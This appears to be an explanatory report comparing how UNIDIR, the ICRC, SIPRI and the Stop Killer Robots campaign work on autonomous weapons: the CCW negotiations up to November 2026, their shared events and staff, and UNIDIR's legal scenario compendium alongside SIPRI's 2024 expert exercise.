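# UNIDIR's relations with the ICRC, SIPRI and Stop Killer Robots on autonomous weapons

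## What are the four organisations, and what does each want?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies disarmament and international security, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Three other organisations work on the same weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent research institute in Sweden. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. The ICRC also wants new binding law, while UNIDIR and SIPRI, as institutions, take no side on whether there should be any.

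### The law and the talks

Autonomous weapons can use existing technology. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches a pattern in its memory fits the definition, because the person who launches it does not know exactly what it will strike or when. UN documents call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS).

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight, whatever weapons they use. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians. Governments in the Geneva talks agree that these duties cover autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether the duties are enough, given that a commander has to make these judgements about a particular attack and an autonomous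 weapon leaves part of that attack undecided.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add a protocol to it for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The usual precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before anyone had used it. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began the following year. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the treaty's parties, has held the talks. It decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. States and organisations also hold side events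 (briefings or workshops with no formal standing in the talks) around the official sessions.

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned states' proposals into a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. Delegates call these drafts the rolling text. Many who want new rules favour a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

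### Four kinds of organisation

The UN General Assembly established UNIDIR in 1980 and approved its statute in 1984. The statute makes UNIDIR an autonomous institution within the UN framework and tasks it with independent research on disarmament. Its trustees are the members of the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament matters. The Secretary-General appoints its director, and voluntary contributions pay for most of its work. UNIDIR is therefore part of the UN, but it does not speak for the Secretary-General or carry out his policy.

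The ICRC is much older and has a more unusual legal status. Five citizens of Geneva founded it in 1863, and it remains a private association under Swiss law, governed by an assembly of Swiss nationals who choose their own new members. But states have given it the right, through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, to visit prisoners of war and to offer its services to the parties to a conflict. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which states helped to adopt, also give it the task of spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing the law's development. This is why the ICRC writes proposals for weapons treaties, although it is best known for relief work and prison visits.

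SIPRI is an independent foundation with no comparable public mandate. The Swedish parliament decided to create it in 1966, and an international governing board oversees it. It receives a yearly grant from the Swedish government and project money from elsewhere. Its researchers study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament, and many people outside the field know it for its figures on military spending and arms transfers.

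A group of NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. It now has several hundred member organisations. A steering committee of members leads the coalition, and an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, heads its staff. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 are especially important to its dealings with UNIDIR. Human Rights Watch, a New York research and advocacy organisation, coordinated the campaign in its early years. Article 36 is a small British group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It brought into use the phrase "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over each use of force.

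The attendance list for the CCW's November 2025 meeting gives a fair picture of these bodies' standing there. The United Nations (2025) placed UNIDIR among the observers, next to the UN Mine Action Service. It listed the ICRC with the European Union under "organisations", and Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 under academic and non-governmental organisations. SIPRI was not on the list, but its absence means little because the parties opened that meeting only to take administrative and procedural decisions.

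### What each says about new law

Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended new binding rules in two tiers, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because it argues that someone who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack with it is lawful. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine process, and partly because of the difficulty of recognising, say, a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

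For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes limits that states could combine:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon may operate;
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on the human-machine arrangement, so that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

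An air-defence system firing at incoming missiles could stay legal under these rules. A drone hunting for people could not.

Stop Killer Robots wants much of what the ICRC wants. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign invites visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", but it sums up its policy more broadly as new international law to ensure human control over force. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and all those that use sensor data to target human beings. It also wants positive obligations to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control. The campaign puts more emphasis than the ICRC on the moral argument, made under the heading of "digital dehumanisation", that a machine that targets people reduces them to data.

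UNIDIR and SIPRI have no equivalent list of demands. Their researchers make recommendations, sometimes pointed ones, but on their own behalf. UNIDIR's publications carry a notice that the views in them are not necessarily those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors, and SIPRI's governing board disclaims responsibility for the views SIPRI publishes. A UNIDIR paper that sets out options for regulating autonomous weapons is therefore not evidence that UNIDIR favours a treaty.

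### Two appeals, and several UN voices

The confusion is understandable because the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, has twice called for a treaty. In October 2023 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified". Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that they again did not call for a blanket ban. Guterres and Spoljaric described the coming CCW conference as the clearest available path to binding rules.

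Guterres spoke there as Secretary-General, and Spoljaric for the ICRC. UNIDIR did not sign either appeal, and its statute does not commit it to the Secretary-General's policy. The General Assembly is made up of states and can pass resolutions by majority. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions for a text calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 listed the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus; China abstained. The CCW has its own membership and decides by consensus, and the General Assembly cannot instruct it.

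### Where the talks stand

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The agreed elements include a description of LAWS, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. In den Bosch called them "a monumental result" when he presented them to diplomats the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

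The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited using LAWS when users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC later said in a working paper, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. It was probably referring to the December ban or a later version of it. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on targeting people, was missing even from the December draft. The closest provision was a recommendation that states restrict LAWS to "military objects". The ICRC thought the GGE had ended up restating general principles of IHL.

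Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not fully reflect the group's progress. In an August brief, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, 66 of them CCW parties. Days before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act there would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

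Governments arrived with incompatible plans. The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had taken much the same line in September, adding that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria and six other countries wanted a protocol within a year and proposed to settle the open issues in the course of negotiating it. Another general discussion, Austria's delegate had said, would not resolve them. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with what the conference finally adopted:

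| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

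Support for binding rules was broad. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, put the figure at around 100. That was not enough, because decisions required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft on the screen still had the GGE "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

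Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and the conference's final document does not identify who objected to what. But Farge, reporting for Reuters, also described hours of argument over a few words and said Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

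The conference decided to extend the GGE for two years and have it write an instrument by consensus. The instrument is to specify the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements. On paper, this goes further than the 2023 mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that presented the decision that way, saying the parties had agreed to begin drafting.

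The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, hailed a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Some observers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could veto the result. Within the CCW, the GGE next meets on 1–5 March 2027, and any recommendation in 2028 to adopt a binding protocol will again need consensus.

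## Where have they worked together, and with which academics?

UNIDIR and the other three organisations have mostly met as guests at one another's events. In 2014, UNIDIR and ICRC staff contributed to each other's expert meetings, and people from Stop Killer Robots' member groups attended both. Since then, the organisations have usually provided a speaker or two for one another's panels. UNIDIR and SIPRI organised a conference together in January 2026, but it dealt with nuclear risk. In its recent work on autonomous weapons, UNIDIR has mainly worked with governments and universities.

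### The expert meetings of 2014

Several institutions arranged expert meetings in the months before the CCW first discussed LAWS in May 2014. Mary Wareham, who coordinated Stop Killer Robots from Human Rights Watch, listed six of them in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) and wrote that the campaign's representatives went to every meeting open to civil society. Her list begins with a meeting on armed drones and robots that UNIDIR and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights convened in Divonne, France, in December 2013, and ends with the ICRC's expert meeting of 26–28 March 2014. She left out a three-day meeting that UNIDIR also held that March, although Richard Moyes of Article 36 took part.

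UNIDIR's March meeting was small. In a footnote to *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR thanked eleven participants, and two other people for additional expertise. The ICRC's meeting was larger and more official. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) lists officials from 21 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, as well as 13 individual experts.

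| | UNIDIR's meeting, March 2014 | ICRC's meeting, 26–28 March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| From UNIDIR | Kerstin Vignard and colleagues | Kerstin Vignard |
| From the ICRC | Neil Davison (additional expertise) | Neil Davison and eight colleagues |
| From SIPRI | Nobody | Nobody |
| From campaign members | Richard Moyes (Article 36) | Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch), Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey (International Committee for Robot Arms Control) |

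Three people contributed to both: Vignard, UNIDIR's chief of operations; Davison, the science adviser in the ICRC's arms unit; and Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns's 2013 report to the Human Rights Council had prompted the first debate among governments on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC listed Sharkey only as a professor at the University of Sheffield, but he also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that co-founded the campaign. Counting him, three of the ICRC's 13 individual experts came from campaign organisations. The ICRC also invited Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thought a ban premature and believed that robots might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. He spoke in the same session as Sharkey.

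Few people knew the subject in 2014, so the same experts often spoke at different meetings. Seven of the 18 who addressed the CCW's first meeting in May, including Arkin, Sharkey, Heyns and Asaro, had spoken at the ICRC's meeting seven weeks earlier. The presence of people from UNIDIR and the ICRC at the same event that year is therefore weak evidence of a partnership. The ICRC held its meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and its report does not identify anything that Vignard contributed to the discussion.

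UNIDIR convened another meeting in May 2014, on Article 36's idea of meaningful human control. According to the acknowledgements in UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), Moyes and Davison returned, joined by Moyes's colleague Maya Brehm and by Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. This was probably the event described in Monash University's *Second UNIDIR Expert Meeting on The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which dates it to 20 May, four days after the CCW's meeting ended.

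In October, Moyes presented his organisation's concept at a UNIDIR lunchtime panel. The programme for UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014) also lists a Norwegian academic on cyberweapons and UNIDIR's John Borrie on accidents in complex systems. Officials from Switzerland and the Netherlands, which funded the project, gave opening and closing remarks. UNIDIR gave a campaign member a platform to explain its main idea to diplomats without endorsing the campaign's policy, which at the time was a pre-emptive ban.

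### The campaign before UNIDIR's trustees

The campaign also praised UNIDIR in front of its trustees, the members of the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. UNIDIR says the trustees supervise its activities and finances and review its annual work plan and budget.

Brehm (2013), in *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, introduced the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to the board in June 2013, two months after the campaign's launch. Asaro and the physicist Mark Gubrud briefed the board in March 2014. The campaign's *Advising the UN Secretary-General* described both as campaign members and reported that Gubrud's session lasted almost three hours, but the UN's account described Gubrud as an independent expert.

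Brehm returned on 4 July 2014. In her 2014 *Presentation*, she said that expert meetings convened by UNIDIR and others had helped to create "a better and more broadly shared understanding" of the issues. She had attended one of them in May.

The timing was good for UNIDIR, which was in serious financial trouble. At its two sessions that year, the board approved the institute's work plan and budget for 2014–15 and discussed whether UNIDIR could survive. The members unanimously called the situation "unacceptable and unsustainable", according to the UN Secretary-General's *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014). They also noted UNIDIR's project on autonomous weapons.

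Brehm's remark was one sentence in a long speech, not lobbying on UNIDIR's behalf. She spoke under an agenda item on emerging technologies, mostly to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons and for more time at the CCW, and did not mention the institute's budget. The board routinely hears from NGOs, and its report records her talk without saying that it influenced any decision about UNIDIR. The board did not take up her main request either, as its recommendations on emerging technologies that year included a study of drones but no ban on autonomous weapons.

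The board's dual role now also connects UNIDIR to SIPRI. SIPRI announced that Guterres had appointed its director, Karim Haggag, to the board from January 2026, which made him a trustee of UNIDIR. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Haggag does not represent SIPRI there, although SIPRI said it would contribute to international discussions through the appointment. He can help review UNIDIR's plans, which is a more lasting connection than a place on a panel, but this gives SIPRI no authority over UNIDIR's findings.

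### One joint conference and several shared panels

UNIDIR, SIPRI and Nagasaki University's Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition (RECNA) held their joint conference in Geneva on 22–23 January 2026. The announcement for UNIDIR's *Risk at the intersections* (2026) mentions autonomous systems among the technologies converging with nuclear weapons, but none of the six sessions was about autonomous weapons. In the opening session, speakers from all three organisers discussed how AI, cyber capabilities and activities in space might make nuclear escalation more likely. Other sessions covered climate change, the effects of nuclear war, and lessons from the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. SIPRI described the conference similarly.

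On autonomous weapons, the organisations have more often shared panels. SIPRI arranged one on the legal review of new weapons at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on 10 April 2018, during a GGE session. SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin moderated, and the speakers were Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC; Moyes of the group Article 36; and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

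The speakers stressed different points. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports that Goussac urged states to begin reviews early in a weapon's development and regretted that few had ever set up a procedure for them. Moyes wanted reviewers to concentrate on human control, which he thought required good information about how long, where and for what purpose a weapon would operate. Hagström said that perfect predictability was impossible and that a system used outside the conditions it was designed for soon became unpredictable. SIPRI had brought together the ICRC, a leading member of the campaign and a defence researcher, but there was no speaker from UNIDIR.

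SIPRI again had an ICRC speaker on 5 March 2025, at an event about bias in autonomous weapons. Such a weapon might misidentify people if its designers paid too little attention to differences of gender, disability or culture. Officials from Pakistan, Panama and the United Kingdom joined the panel, and over 70 people attended, according to SIPRI (2025). Germany's foreign ministry funded the research behind the event. UNIDIR and ICRC speakers have also shared a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy.

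### Side events at the GGE

The GGE's sessions give all four organisations a reason to be in Geneva in the same week, so they are the obvious place to look for joint work. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes lists of the side events. For the last two years they compare as follows:

| Organiser | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | Two events on applying IHL to LAWS | A preview of its field manual; four scenario workshops |
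| SIPRI | One on bias, with an ICRC speaker | One on buying military AI responsibly, with Canada's defence department |
| Stop Killer Robots | None listed | Three, on the state of the talks, unaddressed humanitarian concerns, and investors |
| ICRC | None listed | None listed |

UNODA (2025) and UNODA (2026) list no other organisation as a co-organiser of any UNIDIR event. On 3 March 2026, SIPRI briefed delegates in Room XII at 9 a.m., and UNIDIR presented its manual in the same room that afternoon. On 31 August, UNIDIR held an early-morning workshop on applying existing law to an imagined military operation, and Stop Killer Robots held a lunchtime event on what the negotiators had failed to address.

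The lists show no joint event between UNIDIR and any of the others over four consecutive sessions. Two years are too few to establish a pattern, though, particularly as UNIDIR had featured Moyes on its own panel in 2014. The lists show who organised each event but only sometimes who spoke, and they may be incomplete. They include no campaign events around either session in 2025, which would be odd for a group that held four side events in four days at the CCW's first meeting in 2014.

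UNIDIR probably has different reasons for working separately from each organisation. It wants officials from every government at its workshops, including those that oppose a treaty, and inviting them jointly with Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one, would make that harder. That concern does not apply to SIPRI, which was also presenting research. The two probably held separate events because each had its own publication to launch, and a joint event would have halved the time for it.

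Both institutes have worked with governments. SIPRI issued its 2026 invitation jointly with Canada's Department of National Defence, and UNIDIR's March 2025 event included officials from the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore. Stop Killer Robots had a speaker at a September 2026 event run by the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The ICRC takes part in the talks directly. It submitted a working paper to the GGE in 2026, and its president spoke in the opening session of UN consultations in New York in May 2025, as did Guterres, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

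### Academic partners

Some academics attend UNIDIR's meetings as experts, and a few have shaped its papers directly. Its first paper of 2014 broke autonomy down into variables, such as predictability and the precision of a weapon's sensors, taken from an unpublished text by Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who had been at the March meeting. Three students from the University of Essex's human rights clinic, supervised by Afonso Seixas-Nunes, did background research for the same paper.

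Human Rights Watch has a much closer relationship with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic than UNIDIR has with Essex. In November 2012 the two jointly published *Losing Humanity*, an influential early report that called for a ban on "killer robots". Bonnie Docherty worked for both. In May 2014 she and two of her students took notes at the CCW's meeting, and Wareham used those notes in the campaign's report. Essex students helped with a UNIDIR paper, but UNIDIR alone took responsibility for it, and it recommended no particular policy.

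UNIDIR's largest recent effort to collect outside views was a series of regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 on how IHL applies to LAWS. It held them in The Hague for Western Europe and North America, in Brasília for Latin America and the Caribbean, in Pretoria for Africa, and in Singapore for Asia and the Pacific. Its partner in Singapore was the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a graduate school at Nanyang Technological University. UNIDIR wanted to find out where governments and specialists in different regions interpret the same rules differently. It also prepared a background paper on the views expressed in government statements, academic work and other publications.

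UNIDIR's *The application of international humanitarian law* (2025) says the officials from the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore who spoke in March 2025 were there to reflect on these consultations. The four regions did not include Eastern Europe, a separate group in most UN bodies that includes Russia. This is a noticeable gap, given how much Russia's position matters in the CCW. UNIDIR later consulted outside scholars again for the collection of scenarios it used in its 2026 workshops.

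### People who link the organisations

Goussac has connections with three of the four bodies. She was at the ICRC when she spoke on SIPRI's panel in 2018, and she has also written for UNIDIR. In March 2026 she presented a SIPRI report on military procurement that she had co-written. The report deals partly with legal reviews and how people and machines should interact, which were the main topics of the 2018 panel.

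Three UNIDIR directors have also held posts at SIPRI or the ICRC. Renata Dwan, who became director in 2018, had earlier led research on armed conflict at SIPRI. Her successor, Robin Geiss, had been a legal adviser at the ICRC. The Swedish government appointed Patricia Lewis, a former UNIDIR director, to SIPRI's governing board.

Such careers are common in Geneva, where a fairly small number of lawyers and arms specialists move between institutes, international organisations and universities. They make it easier to find a speaker or reviewer, and they help explain why the same legal questions come up at events with different hosts. They do not commit a current employer to a former employer's policy. For example, UNIDIR took no institutional position on a binding treaty under Geiss, although he had worked for an organisation that now wants one.

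## How does UNIDIR's research differ from the others' advice and advocacy?

In its main 2026 publication on autonomous weapons, UNIDIR describes hypothetical military operations and leaves governments to answer legal questions about them. SIPRI has also used hypothetical operations, but it published what its participants thought and based recommendations on their views. The ICRC answers many of the same legal questions itself and concludes that states need a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots campaigns for one.

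### What "neutral" means for each body

UNIDIR claims to be neutral on questions of law and regulation. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina call their *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* a "neutral technical resource" and tell anyone who runs an exercise with it not to advocate particular legal interpretations or regulatory outcomes. All three work at UNIDIR, which, as usual, attributes the views in the publication to them and not to itself.

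SIPRI calls itself independent, which leaves its researchers free to give advice. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) wrote that they did not advocate a single solution, but they made three recommendations to states. The recommendations are consistent with this because none is for or against adopting a treaty.

The ICRC describes itself as "impartial, neutral and independent", but its neutrality is mainly about wars. It does not take sides between the parties, partly because it needs both to let it reach prisoners and the wounded. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's principle of neutrality also rules out joining political controversies, and a government that opposes a treaty might say that the ICRC has done so. But the ICRC regards strengthening humanitarian law as part of its mission, and it proposes the same rules to every state.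 In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), many sections of legal analysis end with a rule that the ICRC wants in a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots does not claim to be neutral on this question. In *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the GGE, the campaign said that states should negotiate the rolling text into a binding instrument. It also asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from a section on measures such as testing and weapons reviews, because it wanted those measures to become legal obligations themselves.

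### How UNIDIR's compendium works

UNIDIR published the compendium on 15 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*. It grew out of the institute's regional consultations in 2024 and 2025, which suggested that many disagreements about autonomous weapons were long-standing disagreements about IHL that the new weapons had intensified. Governments were not ready to agree on one interpretation, but they were interested in practical steps to help their forces comply.

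In diplomatic talks, states agreed that the right kind of human control depends on the "operational context", but UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) criticises the discussion for remaining very abstract. The compendium supplies 43 contexts. Twenty-nine are set in a war between two fictional coastal states, Alpha and Beta, and the other 14 in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. They include a submarine contact near an undersea cable, a strike on a senior commander and attacks on a supply convoy.

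Every scenario follows the same template:

- a short account of the situation, with the mission and the targets that the commander may attack;
- several ways to use an autonomous weapon, with the main risks of each;
- conditions that users can change, such as visibility, jamming or the presence of civilians, each in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version;
- legal questions, grouped under principles such as distinction and proportionality.

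The paper does not rank the possible uses or judge whether they are lawful. It also leaves out particular weapons, military doctrines and rules of engagement, so that each government can add its own. This gives everyone the same starting point without anyone having to reveal secrets. A ministry can ask whether its forces could lawfully use a weapon it already has in the scenario. Or it can start from the mission and work out what a lawful weapon would need, such as better sensors or a reliable way to call off an attack.

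In a typical exercise, lawyers, officers, engineers and diplomats choose one use of an autonomous weapon and discuss how the law applies, then change a condition and reconsider. The facilitator records anything the group adds, so that nobody mistakes a conclusion about the altered scenario for one about the original. If participants drift into a general political debate about autonomous weapons, the facilitator should bring them back to the mission.

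The compendium, which UNIDIR calls "the first of its kind", is new in giving officials a large catalogue they can use without UNIDIR present. SIPRI and the ICRC had already used scenarios on these weapons in a joint report in 2020, and UNIDIR had reported on its own tabletop exercises in 2021. UNIDIR plans a digital version of the compendium, along with training and workshops in individual countries.

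### SIPRI's exercise of 2024

SIPRI ran its exercise in Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024, with 22 named experts from governments, universities, civil society and the ICRC. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes two imaginary loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The Alpha-100 attacked tanks and the Beta-100 attacked people. Participants first reviewed each weapon as if deciding whether any armed force should have it. They then said what limits they would put on its use in a particular mission.

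| Case | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Attacking tanks where there are no civilians | Most accepted it |
| Attacking pick-up trucks in military use | More than half would never allow it |
| Attacking soldiers in trenches | Evenly divided |
| Attacking civilians who are taking part in the fighting | All found the scenario unacceptable |
| Recognising targets with software trained by machine learning | About half would rule it out |
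| Software that goes on learning after launch | Most would rule it out |

In the machine-learning example, the imaginary upgrade raised the weapon's accuracy score from 85% to 95%. Half the group still objected, arguing that users would understand the weapon less well and so have more trouble predicting what it would do. The other half thought strict limits on the time and area of an attack could make up for this.

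Bruun then drew policy conclusions, suggesting a two-tier approach built around human agency, by which she meant users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control what a weapon does. The first tier would ban weapons and uses that take this ability away. She expected states to have trouble agreeing on what to ban, and thought they might more easily agree on duties in the second tier, such as training users and making sure they know the area of attack.

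The exercise is better evidence of why experts disagree than of how many governments hold each view, because SIPRI chose the participants for their variety and most were lawyers specialising in IHL. But readers can see the results, whereas governments that use UNIDIR's compendium may reach equally clear conclusions and never publish them.

### An assault on trenches

The compendium's scenario Land-103 is a useful test because its main targets include soldiers and no civilians are nearby. The nearest settlement is hours away. Alpha's armoured brigade has to break through 500 metres of Beta's defences in the mountains. A reinforced battalion holds the trenches and bunkers, anti-armour teams cover the approaches, and a command post is near the second trench line. Fog limits visibility but hides Alpha's troops, and waiting would give Beta time to bring up reserves.

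Persi Paoli and colleagues list four possible jobs for an autonomous weapon: suppressing the first trench line, destroying the command post, attacking the anti-armour teams and protecting the engineers who clear a path. Users can make the fog or the jamming worse, and can add the possibility of a small military medical facility, with wounded soldiers among the troops.

The first legal question is whether the weapon recognises soldiers, trenches, equipment or bunkers as targets. Others are whether it can detect people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering), whether it would stop if a soldier surrendered during the attack, and how fog would affect this. Another concerns "denial of quarter", the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The scenario leaves these questions open and does not specify whether the weapon looks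 for people or for structures.

That choice would probably decide the matter for the ICRC, which wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. This is an inference, because the ICRC has not published a view on Land-103, but its reasoning fits the scenario closely. It argues that a sensor might not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one preparing to fire it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious or gesture incoherently, and can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The person who launched the weapon cannot check, because they do not know whom it will strike or when. This problem remains even when no civilians are present. By the ICRC's reasoning, Alpha might also violate the ban on denying quarter if it sent a swarm that could not recognise surrender.

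The ICRC's proposed ban would probably not cover an autonomous weapon that attacked only bunkers, even if there were soldiers inside, because the ban applies to weapons that target people directly. The weapon would still have to meet the proposed restrictions. The scenario already satisfies one of them, since there are no civilians, and the narrow sector helps with another. Alpha would also need to predict the weapon's effects in fog, and either be able to supervise it and switch it off or fit a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The distinction between targeting people and targeting structures could also be hard to maintain. UNIDIR lists the risk of mistaking a decoy bunker for an occupied one, and if the weapon used body heat to tell them apart, it would arguably be targeting people.

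Stop Killer Robots would almost certainly reject a weapon that looked for soldiers. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the GGE that it agreed with the ICRC on this issue and urged states to write explicit rules on anti-personnel systems. It welcomed a draft provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, but did not think this was enough. Its technical argument was that software has "no stable and universal 'combatant' target profile" to recognise. It also mentioned the danger to friendly troops, which UNIDIR lists as a risk for a weapon protecting Alpha's engineers.

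The campaign would still object to weapons with better sensors, because it also believes that only a human can morally justify a decision to kill. In March 2026 it gave bias as another reason for a ban. The ICRC has ethical objections too, although it mostly set them aside in its legal paper. If a weapon could reliably recognise surrender, the ICRC's legal case against anti-personnel systems would be weaker, but both organisations' ethical objections would remain.

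SIPRI's exercise included a very similar attack. The weapon, the Beta-100, could search for armed, uniformed people for up to 20 minutes, even when jamming prevented anyone from calling it off. It recognised raised arms as surrender. Its accuracy was 85% in clear daylight and 65% at night. Opponents thought the risk of killing wounded or surrendering people was too high even with no civilians around. Supporters replied that the user, not the weapon, has to assess whether people are protected, and that the law allows some delay between that assessment and the strike. But they also wanted very strict limits on the time and area of the attack.

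Fog would presumably make some of the supporters more cautious about Land-103, because Bruun found that most participants had serious doubts when a case had more than one source of unpredictability. This was only a tendency. Half the group accepted the original trench attack, which arguably had two such sources, the learned software and the human targets. The exercise did not produce a SIPRI verdict on Land-103, and UNIDIR has none either.

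The two attacks might resemble each other because Yasmin Afina, one of the compendium's three authors, took part in SIPRI's exercise. But trench warfare is an obvious subject for a military scenario, and the three authors could easily have thought of it independently.

### Is the compendium neutral?

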